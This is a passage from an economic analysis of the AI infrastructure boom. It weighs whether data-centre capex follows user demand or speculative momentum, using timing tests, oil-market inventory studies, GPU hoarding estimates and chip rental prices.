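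In the earlier example, past spending reduced the squared errors by a fifth, which gave an F of 6.25. With only 11 observations, the same reduction gives an F of 0.125, but rejecting the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level would require 19.25. The next table shows how much past spending would have to reduce the squared errors for the result to be statistically significant.

| Lags | Usable quarters | Coefficients | Degrees of freedom | Share of squared error that past spending must remove |
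|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 3 | 11 | 31% |
| 2 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 53% |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 76% |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 97% |

With 109 observations and four lags, removing 9% would be enough. In practice the test is slightly weaker than the table shows, because analysts usually work with growth rates. They do this because spending and revenue have both risen throughout the boom, and two rising series can look related when they aren't. Converting to growth rates loses one more quarterly observation and leaves one degree of freedom in the four-lag test.

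A test with one lag is feasible, but it covers only effects that appear within a quarter, and data centres take much longer than that to build. A long enough test would need more lags than the data allow, since even five lags would mean more coefficients than observations.

No published study appears to test AI users' payments against data centre spending in this way. The nearest example, *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026), compares the electricity used by Irish data centres with Irish GDP. Electricity use helped slightly to predict GDP one quarter later, with a p-value of 0.077. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no relation.) Because the paper tested four lag lengths, it multiplied the p-value by four, a standard correction, and got 0.31. The weak relation disappeared when the paper used only the 16 quarters of the AI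 era. It concludes that the sample is too short to establish the direction of the relation. Even a clear result would have been weak evidence of whether users are paying for the data centres, because Irish GDP is a poor measure of demand for AI.

A longer sample may include years when the relation was different. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, estimate how NASDAQ share prices relate to productivity, investment in information technology (IT) and patents. They then remove the part of prices that these measures explain and check whether the rest still looks like a bubble. For the AI rally from 2020 to 2025, they find no explosive growth left over. Their Granger tests broadly support the method, but another test shows that the estimated relation was not stable in either the AI rally or the dotcom boom. They also acknowledge that a boom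 in share prices could itself raise IT investment, in which case their adjustment would remove some of the bubble along with the fundamentals. Their result is therefore weak evidence against momentum, because it depends on the direction of causation, which is what a timing test is meant to find.

The AI boom has probably changed in a similar way, as companies that could build from their own cash in 2023 have come to need outside money. A regression that combines the two periods estimates a single average effect of finance, even though that effect was very small in the first period and large in the second.

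### How correct forecasts put spending first

Foresight and momentum can also produce the same order of events, and more data would not solve that problem. In an imaginary industry with foresight, companies know how much users' payments will grow, and they order $4 of equipment two quarters ahead for each extra dollar of quarterly payments. In an imaginary industry with momentum, companies spend whatever enthusiastic investors will give them. Investors also fund start-ups, which rent the new machines two quarters later and add $1 to quarterly revenue for every $4 of equipment, while ordinary users pay the same as before.

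| Quarter | Spending | Reported revenue | Users' payments, with foresight | Users' payments, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 12 | 42 | 42 | 40 |
| 4 | 12 | 47 | 47 | 40 |
| 5 | 28 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 6 | 16 | 53 | 53 | 40 |
| 7 | 36 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 8 | 40 | 64 | 64 | 40 |

Revenue grew by 3 in both quarter 5 and quarter 6, so an analyst who looked only at past revenue might forecast growth of 3 in quarter 7. Dividing the 28 spent in quarter 5 by four gives the correct growth figure, 7. Past spending improves the forecast in both industries, and with enough quarters like these, a Granger test on spending and reported revenue would give the same result for both.

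The test is more useful if the analyst can replace reported revenue with users' payments. Spending should then predict payments if companies are anticipating real demand, but not if momentum is driving the spending. Spending could also predict payments because a shortage had been holding customers back, but that would be evidence of real demand too. A failure to predict payments is harder to interpret, because the expected users might arrive later. The data is also lacking, since nobody publishes quarterly figures for what end users pay across the industry.

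Finding that revenue comes first wouldn't show which explanation is right either. Companies might be building because users are paying more, or because higher reported revenue has led investors to supply more money, as happens in the momentum loop.

Gilbert and Pfuderer faced the foresight problem when studying commodities. They found that changes in index positions helped predict movements in broad commodity price indices over the following months. They suggested that investors were partly acting on information about where prices were going, and did not conclude that index funds had caused all of those movements.

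### Delays and announced budgets

Whether demand or spending appears to come first also depends on which part of the spending an analyst measures. Poleg's *Three Layers of the AI Buildout* compares Nvidia's revenue, the capex of five large companies and construction spending on American data centres, setting each to 100 in the last quarter of 2022. Nvidia's revenue rose first and fastest, possibly because companies started by putting new chips into buildings they already had. If users' payments began to rise after Nvidia's revenue but before construction spending, an analyst who measured Nvidia's revenue would conclude that spending led demand, while one who measured construction would conclude the opposite.

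Long projects make the order even harder to establish. A company might approve a data centre in early 2025, pay builders during 2025 and 2026, and install most of the chips in 2027. A rise in demand or share prices that prompted the decision would then affect capex through 2027. The date of the decision would be better evidence of its cause than the dates of the spending, but companies rarely publish it.

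Companies do publish budgets, but these create a different problem. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), Amazon told investors to expect around $200 billion of spending in 2026. Its later forecast was about $220 billion, so investors already knew about roughly 90% of that total. Suppose investors like such a plan, Amazon's shares rise on the day it is announced, and Amazon spends the money over the next four quarters. A quarterly Granger test would show that share prices predict spending, as the momentum explanation requires, even though the plan came before the price rise.

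Janus Henderson, an investment firm, put the 2026 spending forecasts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at a combined $730 billion to $760 billion, with $430 billion still to come in the second half of the year. Those figures imply average spending of $150 billion to $165 billion a quarter in the first half and $215 billion in the second. The companies' existing plans therefore already included a rise of 30% to 43%, and an analyst who saw that rise in the accounts and attributed it to events in the summer would be mistaken.

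### Comparing companies and forecasts

Following Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle separately raises the number of observations from 11 to 55 with four lags. If each company has its own constant and each quarter has its own adjustment for events that affect all five, 32 degrees of freedom remain. The test then depends on differences between the companies, which can be large. According to Janus Henderson's figures, Alphabet's cloud revenue was growing by 82% when Amazon's was growing by 37%.

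If companies raise their spending after payments from their own users grow faster than payments to their rivals, that is evidence of demand. If payments grow equally fast but spending rises most at companies whose shares have gained most or whose loans have become cheapest, momentum is more likely. Alphabet's figures would need adjusting first, because its cloud revenue includes payments from Anthropic, which it partly owns. Companies also race each other. When Microsoft builds because Amazon has built, their results are not independent, so 55 observations contain much less information than 55 independent ones would. Apple could be a useful comparison because it has not made a similar jump in AI spending. Adding hundreds of other large companies would help less, since most of them use AI through cloud providers and their own capex has little to do with AI.

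To get round the problem of announced budgets, researchers can subtract analysts' forecasts from what a company reports and study only the difference. S&P Global (2026) asked in August whether hyperscalers' spending would "continue to exceed expectations", which implies that it had already done so. If a company spends more than analysts expected, and a year or two later its users also pay more than analysts were forecasting when it spent the money, its managers probably foresaw demand that outsiders had missed. If users don't pay more than forecast, the managers were wrong, though a feedback loop may not have caused their mistake. The evidence for self-reinforcing expectations would be stronger if companies raised their budgets after unexpected gains in their share prices, while users' payments matched forecasts both before and afterwards.

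Treating the gap between actual and forecast spending as a surprise only works if the forecasts are reasonable. If analysts underestimate spending quarter after quarter, part of that gap is predictable, and the researcher should subtract their usual error before calling the rest a surprise.

### Daily and weekly data

Share prices and some published prices for renting a GPU-hour change every trading day, which allows hundreds of observations a year. If investors are foreseeing demand, the shares of companies that rent out chips should rise when rents are unexpectedly high, and gains in the shares should tend to come before higher rents or heavier use. If momentum is driving the shares, they could keep rising on news of further spending while rents fall and machines sit idle. The analyst needs to track how much computing people are using as well as rents, because a large new data centre can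 lower rents even when demand is growing fast.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured AI use with weekly records from OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The records run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover 380 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. They combined the weekly growth in tokens, dollars spent and active users into one measure, and estimated how closely each company's shares moved with it. The fifth of companies whose shares moved most with AI use later returned 0.60 percentage points a week more than the fifth whose shares moved least.

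General enthusiasm for technology shares explains only part of this gap. The gap was still 0.35 points after Borri and colleagues controlled for the returns on semiconductor shares. It was larger when they measured the use of closed models from leading developers (0.52 points) than of models that anyone can download (0.23 points). In the five days around major model releases, shares in the companies most exposed to AI use outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7%, but a gap remained when the researchers left out release weeks.

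Share prices therefore seem to carry some information about paid use, which fits fundamentals better than pure momentum. However, the study doesn't test whether use leads to data centre spending. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, and its customers are disproportionately developers, some of whom may be spending investors' money. The data are useful for a timing test mainly because they are weekly. With about 120 weeks of growth rates, a test using four lags would have more than 100 degrees of freedom. Researchers could check whether unexpected growth in use comes before new chip orders and bond sales, as it would if companies were responding to demand. If orders and bond sales followed share prices regardless of changes in use, that would point to momentum.

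### Events with outside dates

A timing test is more convincing when the buyer does not choose the date. Hamilton and Wu applied this idea to commodities. Index funds replace their expiring futures contracts on a published schedule, from the fifth to the tenth business day of the month, regardless of the harvest outlook. If their trades moved prices, the expiring contracts should have fallen in price on those days. Of the 12 farm products, only soybeans showed a significant change, and the price of the expiring contract rose instead of falling. But other traders know the schedule and can trade before the funds do, so unexpected events would make a better test.

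Power delays offer a promising way to test whether demand came before spending. Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* reports that Microsoft had $80 billion of orders for its Azure cloud service that it could not fill because it lacked power. The date an electricity company connects a data centre usually has little to do with that month's news about AI. If paying users fill the new machines within weeks at the usual price, those users were probably already waiting for capacity. If the machines stay idle, or only developers funded by investors rent them, the orders were weaker evidence of demand than they seemed. Microsoft might choose to connect the sites with the most eager customers first, so researchers should use delays that the electricity company caused.

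An export ban could provide another test. Suppose a government suddenly stops chip sales to one country, and the chips become available elsewhere. If companies in other countries quickly used them to serve paying users, and the price of renting chips fell little, that would suggest unmet demand. A steep fall in rental prices would suggest that demand outside the restricted country had been weak. Quick sales of the chips would be less convincing evidence of demand, because companies might be buying them to store or to keep them from rivals.

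Outages are shorter and come with almost no warning. When an AI service fails for a day, users can wait, go without, or pay another company. If they pay much more to switch, the service is worth at least that much to them. If most wait and their spending doesn't change, either the work wasn't urgent or switching was too difficult. Outages therefore measure how much users will pay for a few hours of service. A hospital or bank in the middle of a task might pay a high price even if it wouldn't pay that price all year.

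## Idle and hoarded capacity as a sign of speculation

People who buy oil because they expect its price to rise, rather than to burn it, have to store it. Commodity economists therefore looked for speculation in oil inventories, which avoided some of the problems they had with flows and timing. An analyst of data centres can similarly look for unused chips, empty buildings and reserved power, though these are harder to count than barrels of oil and companies have more reasons other than speculation to hold them.

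### Why surplus oil should pile up

Hamilton (2009) starts from an identity that holds whatever traders believe:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ + Zₜ − Xₜ

Here I is the stock of oil in storage, Z is the oil producers supply, and X is the oil people use. If speculators hold the price too high, X falls below Z and the difference goes into storage.

The surplus could be very large. Producers supplied about 85.5 million barrels a day in the first half of 2008. Hamilton estimated that if the price had stayed at its 2005 level of $55 a barrel, growth in world income would have raised demand to about 90.5 million. The price therefore had to rise enough to cut demand by 5 million barrels a day. The size of that rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.06, the price would have had to reach $142, close to its actual peak, but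 with an elasticity of 0.10, only $97.

If the price elasticity of oil demand had been 0.10 and speculators had held the price at $142 a barrel, people would have used about 82.3 million barrels a day, and nearly 100 million barrels a month would have gone into storage. But American refiners' stocks were well below normal in late 2007 and early 2008, when the price was rising fastest. Hamilton concluded that users responded to the price less than an elasticity of 0.10 implies.

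### Separating three causes of a price rise

Low oil stocks alone don't rule out speculation, because a supply failure can reduce stocks while speculators are adding to them. Kilian and Murphy built their model to separate the two effects. It uses four monthly variables: growth in world oil production, world economic activity, the inflation-adjusted price of oil, and the change in world oil stocks. They measured economic activity by freight rates for dry cargo ships. Nobody publishes world oil stocks, so they estimated them by multiplying American crude stocks by the ratio of rich countries' petroleum stocks to American petroleum stocks.

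They first forecast each variable from the previous 24 months of all four. The part of each month's figures that the forecasts miss is a surprise, and the directions of the surprises are clues to the cause:

| | Supply falls | Demand for current use rises | Speculative demand rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil production | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| World economic activity | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Price of oil | Rises | Rises | Rises |
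| Oil stocks | Either | Either | Rise |

The price rises in every column, so the price alone isn't enough to identify the cause. When speculators want more oil in storage, the extra oil has to come from producers pumping a little more or users burning less. Economists call the entries in the table sign restrictions.

In any real month, several of these causes can act at once, and many combinations would fit the data. Kilian and Murphy generated five million ways of dividing the surprises among the causes and rejected any that broke the sign restrictions or a few other rules. For example, they assumed that a 1% rise in the oil price can raise production by at most 0.025% within the month, because wells respond slowly. Only 14 of the five million remained, and the main results hold for all of them.

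In these results, unexpected growth in demand for current use explains nearly all of the price rise from 2003 to mid-2008. Professional forecasters repeatedly underestimated growth in those years, especially in Asia, which makes such a long run of surprises in the same direction plausible.

Speculation mattered more in earlier oil price swings. After the Iranian Revolution, world oil production was back above its previous level by April 1979, yet traders kept adding to their stocks and the price kept rising. In 1986, traders who had lost faith in the OPEC cartel cut their stocks, which helped bring the price down.

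Oil stocks can fall even while speculators are buying oil to store, as Kilian and Murphy argue happened when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The price jumped and stocks fell slightly, but the fall was far too small for one of the largest supply losses in history. Kilian and Murphy attribute this to two nearly offsetting causes. Refiners drew down oil to replace the lost supply, while traders who feared an attack on Saudi Arabia bought oil to store. They estimate that speculative demand caused about a third of that month's price rise.

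These results depend on the stock data. Kilian and Lee (2013), in *Quantifying the Speculative Component in the Real Price of Oil*, reran the model with figures from a private company, Energy Intelligence Group, which also counts oil on ships. They found that speculative demand added $5 to $14 a barrel in mid-2008, depending on the data, and nothing between early 2003 and early 2008. Even the higher figure is only about a tenth of oil's peak price of $145.

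Where no measurements exist, the compilers of the private figures sometimes assume that a country's stocks equal a fixed number of days of consumption. Such an estimate cannot reveal hoarding, because it rises only when consumption does. This weakness will matter for chips.

### Speculation that leaves no stock

Hamilton pointed out how speculation could raise the price of oil without adding to stocks. If drivers buy the same amount of petrol at any price, refiners can pass on the whole increase and no surplus appears. Kilian and Murphy replied by estimating the price elasticity of demand at 0.26, about four times the usual figure and high enough that speculation should leave a visible surplus. Earlier studies had mostly failed to separate changes in supply from changes in demand. When demand grows, price and quantity rise together, which hides how much a higher price alone would reduce use.

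The reply makes the two best-known arguments for fundamentals hard to reconcile. If we put 0.26 into Hamilton's calculation, the price needs to rise only from $55 to about $68 to remove 5 million barrels a day of demand. Explaining $142 by demand alone would then require a shortfall of about 24 million barrels a day at the old price. This doesn't refute Kilian and Murphy, because they don't rely on Hamilton's estimate of the shortfall. Hamilton thought that money flowing into futures had helped push the price too high by July 2008, but that unresponsive demand and flat production were the main causes.

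Another objection, which *Short-run Price-Inventory Dynamics in Crude Oil Market* (Jin, 2013) attributes to Parsons, is that storing oil pays only if the price is going to rise. If traders push up today's price and all future prices by the same amount, nobody gains by storing oil. But if users cut back at the higher price, the surplus still has to be stored, so this objection also holds only if users don't cut back or producers pump less.

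Producers can speculate by leaving oil in the ground. In April 2008 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said he had ordered some new finds left untouched for future generations. In the model this counts as a fall in supply, and Kilian and Murphy found that such falls had little effect on the oil price between 2003 and 2008.

Juvenal and Petrella (2014), in *Speculation in the oil market*, give speculation a bigger role. They argue that a handful of variables contains too little information to identify the causes of oil price movements, so they use a much larger dataset. They find that global demand is still the largest cause and speculation the second largest. Kilian reports in *Oil Price Spike Exacerbated by Wall Street Speculation?* that an earlier version of their paper attributed 15% of the 2003 to 2008 price rise to speculation, 58% to global demand and 9% to supply.

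Kilian, who was defending a rival model, objects that they treated speculation by producers and by traders as a single cause, although Saudi Arabia raised production in 1990 while traders were building stocks. Their estimates also imply that speculation makes the world economy boom. Kilian objects that, if this were right, more oil speculation would be a remedy for a weak economy.

*Informational Frictions and Commodity Markets* (Sockin and Xiong, 2013) helps explain the strange result. In its model, manufacturers buy a commodity such as copper without knowing how strong the world economy is. Each has some private information about the economy and can see the copper price, which reflects what other buyers believe. A higher price gives a manufacturer a reason to buy less copper, but it is also a sign that other manufacturers expect good times. Since manufacturers sell to one another, each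 has a reason to expand when the others do.

Suppose financial traders push the copper price up by 10%. The extra cost alone would cut a manufacturer's purchases by 3%, but the manufacturer also takes the higher price as a sign of a strong economy, which raises its purchases by 5%. It therefore buys 2% more copper and uses it in its products, so no stock builds up. For this reason, Sockin and Xiong warn against using inventories to detect speculation. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how often the second effect is larger. The mistake lasts only until manufacturers sell their goods and learn how strong the economy really is.

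The most serious objection for computing is that speculation can itself keep chips busy. A company that sees rivals buying every available chip may conclude that AI demand is strong and start training more models of its own. An analyst looking for idle machines will then find none, so we also need to know whether the chips are serving paying customers or running research that the company started because everyone else seemed to be expanding.

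### What companies can hold

Companies can't store GPU-hours, but they can hold chips, buildings, power reservations and rental contracts that they aren't using. If a chip loses a fifth of its purchase price each year and financing costs 10%, leaving it unused for a year costs about 30% of its price. Land and grid connections lose little value and may gain some. A company that wants to secure future capacity therefore has reason to acquire sites and power first, so a large stock of idle chips is a stronger sign of speculation than one of empty land.

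Suppliers' purchases are the easiest to follow. Every quarter, Nvidia reports its inventory and its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity. Manufacturing Dive reported that these commitments rose from $119 billion in the first quarter of Nvidia's financial year to $279 billion in July 2026. They then rose to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The commitments more than tripled in two quarters, while quarterly revenue grew by 42%.

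Nvidia spent about $29 billion on the goods it sold in the latest quarter, so $390 billion would cover more than three years of sales at the present rate. Nvidia evidently expects to sell much more than it does now. NVIDIA's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026) shows that $92 billion of the July total is due by the end of January 2027. Nvidia's forecasts imply that the goods it sells in those two quarters will cost around $66 billion. Some of the remaining $26 billion probably pays for manufacturing capacity, but some is likely to go into stock. A company growing this fast needs more parts in hand, so the useful measure is inventory relative to the next quarter's expected sales.

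Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects the chip shortage to last at least until early 2028 and memory prices to rise further next year, according to Manufacturing Dive. Buying early for those reasons is speculation as economists define it, which includes any buying for future use. It may also be sensible, as it was in 1990 to fear for Saudi oil supplies. A growing stockpile shows that buyers expect scarcity, but not whether users' demand or other buyers' hoarding will cause it. Only scarcity caused by hoarding would count as reflexive momentum.

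A commitment to buy parts also isn't a stockpile yet, because the parts haven't been made. It may even ease the shortage later, if the firm order leads a memory maker to build a factory.

Nvidia now reserves sites as well. It has secured 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI at a SoftBank Energy campus, according to SiliconANGLE. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives a ratio of about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to 50 megawatts, so the reserved capacity could power about two million chips. An analyst who counts this reservation should check whether OpenAI or a builder has also counted it. Developers can make totals of reserved capacity even less reliable by asking several electricity companies for a connection when they intend to build only once.

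The available measures are uneven:

| What companies hold | Measure | Latest figure | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts and chips at the supplier | Nvidia's supply commitments | $390 billion, November 2026 | Nvidia, every quarter |
| Chips awaiting power | Chips delivered minus chips switched on | No regular count, but Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders it lacked the power to fill | Companies, occasionally |
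| Buildings | Signed leases that have not begun | $662 billion at five hyperscalers, end of 2025 | Moody's, from company accounts |
| Power | Capacity reserved but not in use | 4.25 gigawatts at one site for OpenAI | Companies, deal by deal |
| Rented chips | Share of chips still available to rent | None on demand, March 2026 | SemiAnalysis, from surveys |
| Installed chips | Share running useful work | No industry figure | Owners, who mostly keep it private |

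The best figures cover the early stages, when companies order parts and sign leases. The figures at the bottom of the table would identify hoarding most directly, but they are missing or show only whether someone has rented a chip.

### Sold out but not in use

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, described a rental market in March 2026 in which nobody could find a chip. Customers renting chips on demand could give them back at any time, but were keeping them even though rents had risen. When the firm tried to rent 64 of Nvidia's older chips, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. AI developers were also renewing contracts on old chips, which kept those chips off the market.

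Oil companies did much the same in 1979. According to a history of OPEC quoted by Kilian and Murphy, most of the big companies cut their deliveries to other buyers by 10% to 30%, or stopped them altogether, and held on to their own oil until the situation became clearer. The book's author called the shortage "purely psychological", and one dealer called it "precautionary".

Customers may have kept their chips during the AI shortage because they were using them, so this shortage was not necessarily psychological as well. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised sales nearly tripled in the same quarter, from $9 billion to over $25 billion, so demand for current use was growing. The firm also heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters. Those customers had rented more than they needed, but they rented the surplus to others instead of hoarding it.

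The SemiAnalysis report doesn't show how much hoarding there was, because it has no figures for how many rented chips were idle. SemiAnalysis also helps customers find chips to rent and sells data on the market, so it sees the shortage up close but also benefits somewhat if people take the shortage seriously.

A customer might sensibly keep paying for idle chips if it fears it couldn't get them back later. Say a start-up rents 64 chips at $2 an hour and won't need them for three months. Keeping them costs about $280,000. If it gives them up and can't replace them, it will lose $1 million of profit. If the chance of that is one in four, the expected loss is $250,000, so it should release the chips. If the chance is one in three, the expected loss is about $333,000, so it should keep them. But each customer who keeps idle chips makes it harder for others to find any, which gives them a reason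 to do the same.

Low vacancy can be a result of hoarding, because a data centre's vacancy rate measures only the share of its capacity that no tenant has leased. If tenants lease 98 of a building's 100 megawatts but use only 45, the vacancy rate is 2% even though more than half of the capacity is idle. If they gave back what they weren't using, vacancy would rise to 55% without any fall in demand for computing.

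SemiAnalysis recommends watching the share of on-demand chips that providers have rented out, since providers rarely change their posted prices. This share is a good measure of how many chips customers want to have. To find out how many chips customers are using, an analyst needs to know how much electricity the chips draw or how many jobs they run. Even then, a developer can keep spare chips busy with experiments of little value, as in Sockin and Xiong's model.

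SemiAnalysis also describes the supply side of the rental market as "self-reinforcing". Neoclouds that see prices rising rush to buy hardware before it gets more expensive, which tightens supply and raises prices again. At the same time, some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters because servers had become too expensive. Like producers who leave oil in the ground, they kept supply off the market, which also lowers vacancy. A shortage can therefore reflect growing use, precautionary buying and withheld supply at the same time, as in the oil market in August 1990.

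### Chips that are waiting for power

Chips can sit idle because a site lacks power rather than because a company is hoarding them, and demand may be as strong as ever. SiliconANGLE quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that land, power and a building shell are "often two to three years out". Chips take less time. In March 2026 a customer could expect a new cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by June or July. If a company orders chips for a site and the electricity company then connects it six months late, the chips sit in boxes while customers wait for them.

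An analyst can estimate how many chips are idle for lack of power by comparing the electricity new chips need with the new capacity connected for them. If 24,000 chips need 50 megawatts, including power for the other equipment, each chip needs about 2.1 kilowatts and a million need about 2.1 gigawatts. If electricity companies connected only 1.7 gigawatts for those million chips, about 185,000 could not run, even if customers wanted to use them. The estimate is rough because companies also put new chips into old buildings, where they use the power supply of the machines they replace.

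Chips that sit idle because a site has no power may still have been hoarded. The connection date promised when the chips were ordered is better evidence of this than the current state of the building. A company that expected the site to open within a month was unlucky if the connection came late, but one that knew there would be no power until 2028 chose to hold the chips, perhaps because it expected higher prices or wanted to keep them from a rival.

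### Splitting a year's purchases

Suppose cloud companies in an imaginary country buy a million chips in a year. At the end of the year they have switched on 780,000 and still have 220,000 in boxes. With full access to their records, we could sort the chips like this:

| Where the chips are | Number | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Running jobs | 700,000 | Used |
| Spares for faults and maintenance | 30,000 | Used |
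| Being delivered or installed | 115,000 | Waiting |
| At sites where the power connection is late | 75,000 | Waiting |
| Rented to customers who keep them idle in case of need | 50,000 | Hoarded |
| Bought for sites that will not open for over a year | 30,000 | Hoarded |

The industry has used 730,000 of its one million chips, while 190,000 are waiting and 80,000, or 8%, are hoarded. If a chip normally takes six weeks to go from delivery to service, and the industry buys a million a year, about 115,000 would be waiting to enter service at any time.

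An outsider would see only part of this. An analyst who tries to rent chips from providers will find none available and may conclude that nobody is hoarding. Another who uses electricity readings will find that 300,000 chips aren't running and may conclude that companies have hoarded 30% of the year's purchases.

A more careful analyst would subtract the chips in normal installation from the 220,000 in boxes, but the result depends heavily on how long installation takes. If it takes six weeks, late power and hoarding together account for the remaining 105,000 chips, but if it takes ten weeks, they account for only about 28,000. The analyst would also track the ratio of boxed chips to deliveries, because the number of chips in boxes should double if purchases double, even without any hoarding.

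When companies stop hoarding, their orders the next year can fall by twice the 8% they had hoarded. Suppose they again need 920,000 chips for use and normal waiting, but the shortage eases. They no longer buy an extra 80,000, and they can use the 80,000 they hoarded last year. They therefore order 840,000 chips, 16% fewer than last year, although their users want just as much computing.

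## What computing rental prices and futures reveal

Idle chips are hard to count, but rents also give evidence of current demand, because a company that rents a chip is paying to use it now. A chip's purchase price is weaker evidence because it also depends on what buyers expect later rents to be. Housing economists make the same comparison. If rents and house prices rise together, people probably want more housing, but if only prices rise, buyers may be counting on a gain.

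### Rents and chip prices

The most an investor should pay for a chip is the present value of the rent it will earn:

Price = R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + … + Rₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

R₁ is the first year's rent after running costs, r is the return investors require, and n is the chip's life in years. Suppose a chip lasts five years and earns $15,000 in the first, and investors require a 10% return. If they expect the rent to fall by 20% a year, the chip is worth about $39,800. If they instead expect the rent to stay at $15,000, the chip is worth about $56,900. A change in expectations can therefore raise the chip's price by 43% even though nobody is paying more to use it.

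The comparison works less well for new chips than for houses, because a few suppliers set the price. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised their prices in early 2026 by much more than their component costs had risen. Second-hand chips would be a closer match for houses.

Rental prices also partly reflect expectations. The price of a five-year contract depends partly on the renter's guess about the next five years, and some customers pay for idle chips in case they need them later. The shorter the rental, the closer its price is to the value of using the chip today.

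### Rents since 2025

Most price data covers two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200, which belongs to the Blackwell generation. Carmen Li runs Silicon Data, which publishes rental indices. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, she recalls that rents for all chips fell in 2025 and many people expected them to keep falling. Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply, so their arrival should have made H100s less valuable.

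The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Some customers renewed contracts at the same rent they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis expected the price to rise another 15% to 20% by the end of March, to between $2.70 and $2.82.

In mid-October an index of neocloud transactions was $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If the two series are comparable, H100 rents barely changed between spring and autumn.

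Published prices for Blackwell chips are scarcer and much higher. In March, customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s on spot terms, which let Amazon take the chips back at short notice. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 by late November.

| Chip and type of price | Date | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
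| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 | 1.70 |
| H100, one-year contract | March 2026 | 2.35 |
| H100, neocloud transactions | Mid-October 2026 | 2.74 |
| H100, median advertised rent | Mid-October 2026 | 3.53 |
| B200, Amazon spot | March 2026 | 14.00 |
| Blackwell, SpaceX | Late November 2026 | About 11, cut from 15.50 |

### Why published prices disagree

The two October figures for the H100 differ by 79 cents, which is more than the price rose from October 2025 to March 2026. The lower figure is what customers paid, and the higher one is what providers asked. The advertised median came from only 36 listings by 34 providers, so a tiny cloud company counted about as much as a large one.

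Advertised rental prices can also be out of date, because providers of on-demand chips rarely change them and often do so only after contract prices have changed.

Most rental business happens under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. To find the prices in these contracts, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and publishes the range covering the middle half of their answers. It checks the answers against actual transactions, including a few it arranged itself.

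A hyperscaler and a small neocloud can also charge very different rents for the same chip, so an index that adds a hyperscaler's listings may rise even though no customer is paying more. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a separate index designed to prevent such jumps. It rejects implausibly large price changes and, when a source goes missing, temporarily reuses that source's last price. These rules keep out errors, but they could also make a real crash show up late in the index.

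Even a perfect index of new contract prices would not measure what owners currently earn, just as the rent on newly let flats differs from what existing tenants pay. If a third of a neocloud's contracts come up for renewal each year, a rise in the price of new contracts from $1.70 to $2.35 adds only about 22 cents to its average rent in the first year. An analyst should follow one series over time, and check which customers and contracts it covers, before comparing it with anyone's costs.

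### The payback on one chip

An H100 rented for 80% of the year earns money for 7,008 hours. At $1.70 an hour it brings in about $11,900 a year, at $2.35 about $16,500, and at $2.74 about $19,200. Suppose power, staff and repairs cost $3,000 a year and investors require a 10% return. The next table shows the most an owner could have paid for the chip and everything around it if the rent stayed the same for the chip's life.

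| Rent per hour | 3-year life | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | $22,200 | $28,300 | $33,800 | $38,800 |
| $2.35 | $33,500 | $42,700 | $51,100 | $58,700 |
| $2.74 | $40,300 | $51,400 | $61,400 | $70,600 |

The 38% rise in rent to March increased the amount an owner could afford to pay for equipment by 51%, because running costs did not rise with it. But how long the equipment is assumed to last matters just as much. An owner who expects a rent of $1.70 for six years can pay more than one who expects $2.35 for three.

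Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investor's blog, puts the price of a B200 chip alone at $40,000 in late 2025. David Cahn's rule of doubling the chip price gives a full cost of about $80,000, including the chip's share of the data centre. If that cost is split between equipment and buildings in the same proportion as Alphabet's, and the equipment lasts five years and the buildings twenty, the owner needs about $17,000 a year to earn a 10% return. Adding $3,000 a year in running costs and dividing by 7,008 hours, or 80% of the year, gives a break-even rent of about $2.85 an hour.

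SpaceX's reduced rent of $11 is nearly four times that. At $11, the chip would repay the full $80,000 in about thirteen months, so most Blackwell chips are unlikely to earn this much. SemiAnalysis describes four- and five-year contracts that give neoclouds annual returns of 10% to 20%. On the same assumptions, a 15% return needs a rent of only about $3.30. The highest published rents probably come from customers who need chips urgently, and applying them to a whole data centre would greatly overstate its income.

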